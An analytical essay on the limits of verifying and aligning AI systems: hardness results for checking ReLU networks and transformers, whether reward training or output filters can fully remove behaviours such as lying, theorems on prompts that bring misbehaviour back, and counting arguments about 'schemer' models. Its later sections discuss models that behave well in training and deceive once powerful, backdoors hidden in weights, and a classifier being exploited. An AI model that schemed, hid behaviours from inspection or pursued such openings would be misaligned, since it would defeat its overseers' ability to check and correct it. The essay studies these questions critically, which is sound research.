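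### Networks of ReLU neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete, even for simple properties. These properties are linear inequalities, such as "if every input value is between 0 and 1, the output is below 5".

A small network shows where the difficulty comes from:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

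When x is positive, the first neuron is active and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x. When x is negative, the roles reverse and f(x) is again x. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are active, the network is a linear formula and standard methods can quickly check an inequality, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns.

No method can always avoid this growth if P ≠ NP, because neurons can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore compute any logical formula, and deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether any combination of truth values makes the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with one input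 and one output ever outputs a nonzero value.

Katz and colleagues nonetheless verified networks built for a practical use. They tested their program on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. The program proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many of the neurons and split the problem into cases only when necessary. Earlier specialised tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

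### Transformers and very long texts

Transformers have attention layers, which let each position in a text use information from other positions. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position copies from the single position with the highest score, whereas attention in a real language model takes a weighted average. Their transformers accept or reject a text. They prove that deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. This is a safety question if "accept" stands for "misbehave". Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

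The proof uses small transformers that check very long texts. For example, a transformer can accept only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a # after each number:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

At each #, attention finds the previous # and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest text it accepts has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With 40-bit numbers, the transformer is still small, but the shortest accepted text has about 46 trillion symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues also have the transformer compare each count with the one before it. This makes the shortest accepted text at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols long, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

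No deployed model accepts a text that long. If a developer limits prompts to a million tokens, anyone can confirm that a prompt is bad by running the model on it, so the question is again in NP.

A complicated specification can also make verification harder. Engineers use a language called linear temporal logic for rules about sequences of events, such as "the agent never deletes a file before the user agrees". Großmann notes that checking a system against such rules is PSPACE-complete. Gumbau Mezquita claims that checking finite AI systems against specifications in a richer language is also PSPACE-hard, but grants that this does not make every specification hard to check. Engineers have used this kind of checking on hardware and software for decades, so a method can be useful even when the problem it solves is PSPACE-complete.

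### Three demands on a verifier

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies such results to alignment. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned model, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the model. Agarwal argues that a verifier can meet any two of these conditions but not all three. The argument assumes that alignment depends only on the function the model computes and must hold for every possible input.

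Agarwal's first theorem states that verifying any non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. The claim about ReLU networks is too broad. For example, whether a model refuses one particular request is a non-trivial property, but it can be verified by running the model once. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying some properties is NP-hard. This narrower result is enough to show that, if P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all properties.

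Agarwal's second theorem concerns what a verifier can learn from a finite number of tests. Take a model that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Call it aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests no input there must give both the same verdict. Any finite set of tests leaves some aligned model and some misaligned one that produce the same outputs on every test. Agarwal concludes that no sound and tractable verifier can be complete, even if P = NP.

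The proof assumes that the verifier sees only outputs. But Agarwal defines the verifier as receiving the model, and anyone who reads θ can tell 0.04 from 0.06 without testing. The theorem is therefore a limit on behavioural testing, not on verification in general. If P = NP, a program that reads the weights could answer in polynomial time the questions that Katz and colleagues studied.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with interval bound propagation, a method that is sound and tractable but not complete. The verifier starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide. If two neurons always output the same value, which can be anything from 0 to 1, the method gives their difference a range from −1 to 1, although the difference is always 0.

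For the experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method could guarantee this on a region covering 49% of that square, but was inconclusive on regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as a measure of the gap that the second theorem predicts, but the experiment shows only that one quick method is imprecise. An exact verifier could settle the question almost at once, because the 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

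### How small an error rate is hard to check?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking whether a system never gives an unsafe output is coNP-complete. The theorem assumes a type of system that can compute any yes-or-no function of m bits. For any logical formula with m variables, Yao constructs a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. Checking that this system is always safe therefore means deciding whether the formula is true for every combination of truth values, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

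Checking that the failure rate is below a small tolerance is just as hard as checking that it is zero, provided the tolerance is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ. If the formula is false for even one of the 2ᵐ combinations, the system fails on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of inputs, which is already above the tolerance.

The theorem doesn't apply to a tolerance of one failure in a billion once inputs reach 30 bits, because 2⁻³⁰ is already less than one in a billion. Yao nevertheless claims that it makes the tolerances society demands of dangerous technology, including that one, intractable to verify for any sufficiently complex system. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which takes about 16,600 bits, the theorem covers only tolerances below roughly 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than one bad prompt among all the possible ones. Testing to a tolerance of one in a billion still takes three billion runs without a failure, by the rule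 of three, which is a lot of computation but not a coNP-complete problem.

### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for an explanation rather than a proof, but this search can also take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, treat this search as a set of formal problems. One is to find the smallest sufficient circuit, which is the smallest part of a network that still gives the right output after the rest is removed. The local version of the problem requires the right output for one input, and the global version requires it for every input.

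Even the local version can be hard. Suppose every neuron is either on or off. A first layer has 40 neurons, all of them on, and each sends signals to some of the 100 neurons in a second layer. A second-layer neuron is on if it receives at least one signal, and the output is on only if all 100 are on. The smallest circuit that keeps the output on must contain the smallest group of first-layer neurons that together reach all 100. Choosing this group is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and here there are about a trillion possible groups. A quick method that keeps adding whichever neuron reaches the most uncovered second-layer neurons always finds a group that works, but that group may be up to about five times as large as necessary. If P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee a much better result as such networks grow.

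Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported a proof that working out a network's circuits remains hard even when many practical obstacles are removed, and that some versions of the task are inapproximable. Inapproximable means that no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

Researchers often don't need the smallest circuit. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 were informative even though much smaller ones also worked. Matching the network on every input matters more, because a circuit that matches it only on the tested inputs could leave out a rule like "lie after gaining power". Checking this means deciding whether two networks compute the same function, a problem that Wurm proved coNP-hard, according to *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*. *Formal Mechanistic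 Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results don't rule out guarantees that cover a limited range of inputs or don't require the smallest circuit.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst cases?

Großmann cites the theorems of Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and Yao as evidence against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but accepts that they are worst-case results and leave many restricted systems open. Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, as the aircraft networks were. To argue the same for language models, one would have to show that trained models lack the structures that make verification hard, or that verifiers run quickly on them anyway. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode huge counters. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training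 can produce compact transformers that do encode them.

Yao answers that a capable AI system searches for unusual situations to exploit, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This confuses the worst input with the worst network. A system that seeks out dangerous situations gives developers a reason to check every input, but its search doesn't make its weights encode a hard logical puzzle, which is what would slow down a verifier. Yao's answer would be much stronger if an AI system could design its successor's weights to resist inspection. Yao also argues from cryptography that an adversary who builds a network can hide a behaviour in it that no feasible check would detect. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses weights from an untrusted source, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

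Existing verifiers are useful at a limited scale. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with bounded inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress, measured at an annual competition, on feed-forward networks, but say that transformers remain largely out of reach. To matter for alignment, verifiers would have to handle attention and much larger networks. Developers would also need specifications that a program can check, which they still lack for truthfulness.

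A developer can also train a network to be easy to check. In 2018 Gowal and others studied training with interval bounds to produce models whose robustness a verifier can prove. Penalising wide bounds as well as wrong answers during training favours weights for which a quick method gives precise results. Worst-case theorems don't rule this out, because the developer chooses which network to verify. She would have to show that a language model trained this way remains capable enough to be worth using, and that the property she can prove matters for safety.

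The Alignment Research Center looks for heuristic explanations in place of proofs. Mathematicians already reason in a similar way about whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If primes were scattered at random at this rate, the number of ways to write N = 10¹⁸ as a sum of two primes would be roughly

(N/2) / (ln N)² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴.

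An exception would therefore be extraordinarily unlikely. This argument is not a proof, and someone could overturn it by finding a pattern in the primes that the estimate ignores. A heuristic explanation of a network could similarly use the weights to estimate how often the network fails, treating its parts as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. ARC would have to show that such estimates are accurate for trained networks, even though training adjusts their parts to work together. The estimates would also have to reveal failures too rare for testers to find with the same amount of computation.

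## Can training or filtering remove an unwanted behaviour completely?

Developers who find that an assistant sometimes lies usually try to train it not to. Training can make a behaviour much rarer, but the usual methods don't reduce its probability to exactly zero. Some researchers have concluded that the right prompt can always bring the behaviour back.

The last step of a language model gives each possible next token a score s and a probability proportional to eˢ. Since eˢ is positive for every finite s, every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every text. This is not alarming in itself, because the probability can be negligible. A program that picks 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing any given dangerous text of that length. The risk depends on how small training makes the probability and how far a user can raise it again.

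### What reward training aims for

When developers train an assistant by reinforcement learning, they usually reward answers that score highly under a reward function r and penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the new probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

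Without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and none on the rest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would remove bad answers along with most good ones, and that researchers have seen less fluent and less varied text when they train this way. With the penalty, the optimum is

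π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. Apart from a constant, each answer's value for that sliver is r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. At the optimum this value must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the move would help, and solving for π(y) gives the formula. As π(y) approaches zero, the value grows without limit. It therefore always pays to leave an answer some probability, however low its reward, if the reference model could produce it.

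*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula applies equally to rewards based on human preferences and to rewards from automatic correctness checks.

Suppose the assistant lies in 1% of its answers to some prompt, and lies score 10β lower than its other answers. At the optimum, the odds of a lie are

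(1/99) × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

That is about 460 lies in a billion samples. A gap of 20β would leave about one in 48 billion.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. If another prompt makes the reference model lie 99% of the time, a gap of 10β still leaves one lie in about 220 answers. Under the formula, training also amplifies the markers' mistakes. If they score a believable lie 2β higher than the truth, its probability rises from 1% to about 7%. Real training may also not reach the optimum, so a developer can't rely on the formula for the final rate. By the rule of three, she would need about 6.5 million clean tests to confirm a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

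### When a prompt can bring the behaviour back

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied how far a prompt can undo such training. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as honesty. A model's alignment on that behaviour is the average score of the next sentence it produces. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

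P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the ill-behaved part's share of the mixture before anyone enters a prompt. The mixture reflects the many sources of training text, some of which are dishonest or abusive.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable. However long a text by the ill-behaved part already is, the next sentence must on average favour that part over the other by more than a fixed amount d, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any ε above zero, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of about

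(1/d) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] sentences

is enough. The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule. A prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text, and the weights of the parts shift accordingly. The formula grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the ill-behaved part much rarer gives little protection. With α = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about four sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two.

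In the theorem, this length grows in proportion to any instructions the developer places before the conversation. The model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so a user needs more text to outweigh them. Limiting the length of prompts could therefore help, at least in theory.

Reward training might also make a model easier to prompt into unwanted behaviour. In experiments with Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times as large after alignment training as before. If training cuts α from 1% to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ but raises d from 1 to 5, the prompt length in the theorem falls from about eight sentences to four, even though the model lies far less often without a prompt. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that real training has this effect, but they have not proved it.

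### Is a language model really a mixture?

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the result also depends heavily on the framework's other assumptions. Suppose an assistant's software replaces one sentence in a billion, chosen at random, with a lie. Lies then have a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make them more likely. This assistant has no ill-behaved part in the theorem's sense. A part with weight α that always lied would give a run of n lies a probability of at least α, but the actual probability is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which falls below any fixed α as n grows.

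Real language models are probably more like a mixture than this assistant is, because they adapt their style and opinions to the text they are given. Wolf and colleagues found that the internal activity of Llama models clusters according to whether a statement shows good or bad behaviour. They also found that a Llama 2 chat model's behaviour worsened with longer prompts roughly as the theory predicts. But nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They estimated d from these stand-ins, so their values, which range from 5 to 20, describe the model itself only indirectly.

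In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a mixture by training a small Gemma model on answers by two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half the time. After reward training on A questions alone, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. So reward training can work by changing the weights of a mixture, which can make refusals rarer in one setting and universal in another. But Barzdukas and colleagues had to train the mixture into the model, and they do not expect it to closely resemble natural failures.

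*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves, without the mixture assumption, that for several common designs, including GPT-style transformers, almost every setting of the weights can produce any output from some input. These designs add a limited correction to a layer's input instead of replacing it. Take a function x + c(x), where c changes smoothly and stays between −5 and 5. At x = 95 the result is at most 100, and at x = 105 it is at least 100, so some x in between gives exactly 100, however training changes c within those limits.

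However, the inputs in this theorem are lists of arbitrary real numbers, and typed text can produce only some of those lists. The input that makes a chatbot give a particular harmful output may not correspond to any text. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that such an input may exist without anyone being able to find it.

### What a filter can add

Developers often put a filter around a trained model to catch what training has missed. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that this combination still leaves some harm. They call training support-preserving if every answer the model could give before training remains possible afterwards. The definition covers reward training with a penalty and methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as long as nothing sets a probability to exactly zero.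 Their first theorem is that harmful answers keep a positive probability under such training, which follows almost immediately from the definition.

Dutt and colleagues consider filters that may query the model a limited number of times for each prompt and then select an answer. They state that any such filter leaves a harmful rate above some positive floor. But this floor can be extremely low. Suppose 1% of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and a filter that recognises harm perfectly chooses from 16 of them. It fails only if all 16 are harmful, which has a probability of 10⁻³². If the filter can also return a fixed refusal, the harmful rate can be zero. The claim can therefore hold only for filters that must return one of the model's own answers.

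Two further theorems concern filters that can't recognise harm reliably. Under the first, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some models produce harm that no efficient outside filter can detect well. The second covers filters that receive only statistical summaries. Its lower bound on the remaining harm shrinks as the number of queries grows, so it doesn't show that harm persists no matter how much filtering a developer does. The paper only sketches its proofs, and the sketch for this last theorem inverts the ratio in the bound.

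*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones. These models may be contrived.

Dutt and colleagues also ran experiments on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Their simplest filter sampled several answers and passed on the one that looked least risky according to a list of keywords. These are the shares of harmful answers that remained:

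| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the figures as levelling off above zero. But for the largest model, going from 16 samples to 64 cut the rate of harmful answers by a quarter. If the model's 24% rate had been spread evenly over the prompts, a perfect filter with 16 samples would have let through about one harmful answer in eight billion. The remaining 12% must come from prompts that nearly always produced harmful answers, or from harm that the filter missed. The experiments therefore show that these particular filters are weak on difficult prompts. They also relied on keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful. Dutt and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible.

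### When a small probability matters

At a rate of 460 lies per billion answers, a trillion answers would contain 460,000 lies. To keep the number at 460 while use grows a thousandfold, the developer needs to widen the reward gap by ln(1,000) β, or about 7β. She benefits from the gap growing only logarithmically with use, just as the attacker in Wolf and colleagues' theorem benefits from a logarithm. She can widen the gap by punishing lies more heavily. She can also weaken the penalty β, but the model may then lose some of the variety and fluency that the penalty protects.

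Someone who wants the behaviour can also keep trying. At this rate, a million attempts at the same prompt would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends accounts after 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.05% per account. Filters and other safeguards reduce it further, but an attacker will look for prompts that get past all of them at once.

### Methods outside the theorems

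None of these results rules out hard restrictions on a model's answers. Korbak and colleagues describe a target in which forbidden texts have zero probability and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. A developer can reach it by discarding each forbidden answer and drawing another, but only if a program can recognise every forbidden answer. For lies, that is as hard as building a judge of truth. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies only to models that nobody alters during use. In the slides for their paper, they suggest that steering a model's internal activity while it runs might overcome the weakness, but they do not show that it does.

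Filtering the training data acts earlier, by changing the reference model that the reward formula takes as given. If a developer removes every description of how to make a certain toxin, a correct description still has a positive probability, but perhaps no more than guesswork would give it. A prompt can't bring back information the model never learned, although a user can supply the missing text or the model may infer the procedure from related chemistry. Filtering is much less promising against lying, because any model that has learned the truth and can write a different sentence already has what it needs to lie.

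## Are misaligned solutions more numerous than aligned ones?

A counting argument is an inference from how many solutions of each kind exist to what training will probably produce. The reasoning is that if most of the models that could do well in training are misaligned, training will probably produce a misaligned one. Arguments like this are a large part of the case for expecting "schemers", models that behave well in training to further goals of their own.

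### Schemers and dated rules

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares schemers with models that do well in training for other reasons. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, a model needs a goal very close to collecting gold coins or getting reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because collecting coins now may help it get through training and pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so by what Carlsmith calls the "strict counting argument", training will select a schemer, other things being equal.

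Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility that training selects one deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think it won't. To explain the difference between the versions, he imagines guessing where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The numbers matter a little, but Bob may simply prefer Mexican food. Training might also favour one class of model regardless of how many members it has.

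Both versions assume that scheming would serve the model's goals, and Carlsmith has doubts about this. Once a model is scheming, it behaves the same way in training whatever its long-term goal is, so further training could change the goal without affecting the model's score. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme. The goal must also be ambitious enough to justify the effort and risk. Many people could achieve more of what they want as president, but few of them run. Only some of the possible goals would therefore lead to scheming.

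Arvan counts functions instead of goals. In the journal paper that his Scientific American article is based on, he concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because, for any aligned function, infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same evidence.

### Infinitely many rivals

For every future year n, there is a misaligned rule, "tell the truth until year n, then lie", and an aligned rule, "tell the truth in British spelling until year n, then tell it in American spelling". If we list these rules in pairs, one of each kind, half of them are misaligned however far down the list we go. We could also list nine misaligned rules for each aligned one without running out of either, and then 90% are misaligned. Both lists contain every rule once, so we can't determine what share of the rules are misaligned by counting them. For that we need a measure, which assigns a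 weight to each rule or set of rules.

One possible measure halves a rule's weight for every extra bit in its description. To describe a dated rule, we take the plain rule "tell the truth", add instructions for switching to lies, and add a code for the date. Suppose the switching instructions take 20 bits and the code for year n takes ℓ(n) bits. The dated rule then has 2⁻²⁰ × 2^(−ℓ(n)) times the weight of the plain rule. If no code is the beginning of another, the date weights 2^(−ℓ(n)) add up to at most 1. For example, the codes 1, 01, 001 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Therefore

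total weight of all dated rules ≤ 2⁻²⁰ × weight of the plain rule.

With an illustrative figure of 20 bits, the limit is about a millionth, even though there are infinitely many dated rules. With 5 bits, it would be 1/32. Whether training favours short descriptions is also an empirical question. But the calculation shows that "more probable" does not follow from "infinitely many".

It does not protect against a misaligned rule that is short, such as "give the answer that the markers would believe". A single rule like that could have more weight than all the dated rules together.

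A defender of Arvan could reply that any network can compute only finitely many functions, so the misaligned ones do make up a definite share. Suppose that half of all possible answers to each of 1,000 questions are acceptable. If every combination of answers is equally likely, a model gives acceptable answers to all 1,000 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. But by the same reasoning, a trained model would almost never answer 1,000 questions grammatically, and language models do so routinely.

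### The same argument about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this objection with an example from a 2022 study by Caballero and others, in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions from pairs to sums, or about 10 to the power of 430,100,828. The network trained on 992 examples, and about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of these functions get every example right.

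Belrose and Pope calculated that only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million of the functions that fit the training sums also gets more than half of the other sums right. If training picked at random from the functions that fit, no network would learn to add, yet trained networks do. Wider networks can compute more functions, most of them useless, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

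Networks can also compute the useless functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing this. The team found many networks that were almost perfect on the training data but did little better than guessing on new data. Ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new data, although its weights were close to those of many that failed.

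Belrose and Pope therefore show that "most solutions are of kind X" does not imply "training will probably produce kind X". Their example is less helpful for judging how common schemers are. A network that had only memorised its examples would fail on new sums, but a schemer would get them right because it is trying to do well in training and understands what the developers want. Carlsmith replied similarly that a schemer pursues the same goal on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the fact that networks generalise does not by itself count against schemers.

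Training can go wrong without picking at random from the rules that fit the data. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter cites a video game experiment by Langosco and others, in which a model learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the model still went right. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training rounds was enough for the model to learn to go to the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those rounds. Its earlier mistake was a simple rule that fitted the original data, so the simplicity of a rule is a better guide to what can go wrong than the number of rules that fit.

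### Equal chances of what?

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. Even then, we have to apply it to the right set of outcomes. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, instead of to its faces, we would expect dice to often balance on a corner.

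In a paradox from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want to know the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. A side of at most 1 cm also means a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a maximum of 4 cm², so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. If we know nothing else about the factory, we have no reason to prefer one of these answers.

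*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies a paradox from Joseph Bertrand to AI. In the paradox, we draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to choose the line. Similarly, a "random" superintelligent AI could mean one with a random goal, a random program or random weights, and each gives different odds of misalignment.

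One commenter on that post argues that this doesn't matter much, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing. The reply compares AI with animals. Of the sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. But evolution doesn't choose DNA at random, and legs are common among intelligent animals because they are useful. The post's author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it should count for less the more the imagined way of choosing differs from how developers actually train AI.

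Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people can't entirely avoid using something like the principle. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it would be odd to be confident that the murderer is, or is not, among a particular 500 of them. He asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle. This is a reasonable defence of the hazy argument as a starting point. Someone who knew nothing about neural networks should take the possibility of schemers seriously, just as she should have seriously considered that large networks might only memorise. But people now know a great deal about training, and that evidence should quickly outweigh a starting point based on ignorance.

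### Are goals the right thing to count?

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that when one thing explains another, we may apply the principle of indifference only to the thing that explains. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. This restriction would rule out the argument that counts functions for addition without ruling out the one that counts schemers.

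Belrose and Pope answer that a goal is a useful summary of behaviour, as Dennett holds, and doesn't explain behaviour in this way. On their view, a model's behaviour comes from many separate habits. They reject the idea that a model has a "goal slot", a part whose contents training could swap while the rest of the model pursues whatever goal is there. A system flexible enough to pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present task, which would make it inefficient to train. Carlsmith also thinks it quite likely that a model's goals and abilities will be tangled together.

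Even a system with an explicit internal target may not pursue it in a general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program searches through enough plans, it may exploit a quirk of the classifier by choosing one that has staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect it to choose a plot to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

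Belrose and Pope also draw on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but where most small black dots are flies, snapping at black dots would feed it equally well. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection could not favor one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same is true of training an AI.

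This reply works for frogs but does not settle the worry about schemers, which is that a model may behave well throughout training and badly once it has power over people. We can state that worry without mentioning goals. Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate how likely such behaviour is. But their doubts about goals don't make it unlikely, since people also have tangled motives and can still hide a plan for years.

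### Counting programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose work Carlsmith draws on, agrees that counting functions gives absurd results. He replied to Belrose and Pope that we should count algorithms or settings of the weights instead. Many different programs draw the same straight line, because a programmer can add any number of comments or unused instructions to the shortest one. Each bit that a program doesn't need can be 0 or 1, so each unused bit doubles the number of programs that do the same thing.

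With this way of counting, addition far outweighs memorisation. To memorise the 992 sums without using any pattern in them, a program has to store about 14.3 bits for each answer, or roughly 14,000 bits altogether. Its answers to all other sums can be anything, but by the same reasoning as for the dates, all these memorising programs together have a weight of at most about 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times that of all the memorising programs combined. Counting programs therefore gives the right answer about addition, whereas counting functions gives a badly wrong one.

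The same method can be applied to schemers. Suppose that leaving the long-term goal open frees g bits, and that the extra machinery for scheming takes up s bits. Then

number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers = 2^(g − s).

Carlsmith assumes that a large model knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, which allows a rough estimate of g. If almost any of them would do as a schemer's goal but only one would do for an aligned model, g is about 13, the number of bits needed to pick one concept out of 10,000. If scheming requires no extra bits (s = 0), schemers outnumber aligned models by about 8,000 to 1. If it requires 20 extra bits (s = 20), aligned models outnumber schemers by 128 to 1. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the number of possible goals can't settle the dispute without an estimate of s.

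One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that s should be small for a powerful AI. Such a system can already plan and deceive, because those abilities are useful for many tasks, so scheming requires little extra. But Carlsmith wrote in his reply to Belrose and Pope that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do seems more important to him than the simpler goals it can have. Some of this burden is running time, which a count of bits leaves out. A model that tracks both the truth and a cover story has more to compute for every answer than an honest one.

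Alex Turner, an AI researcher who once proved theorems of this kind, agrees with Hubinger that a sound argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, including all the different settings that compute the same function. But since nobody can do this, he concludes that the existing counting arguments give practically no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers. He still worries about misuse of AI and about people giving AI agents large tasks to carry out on their own.

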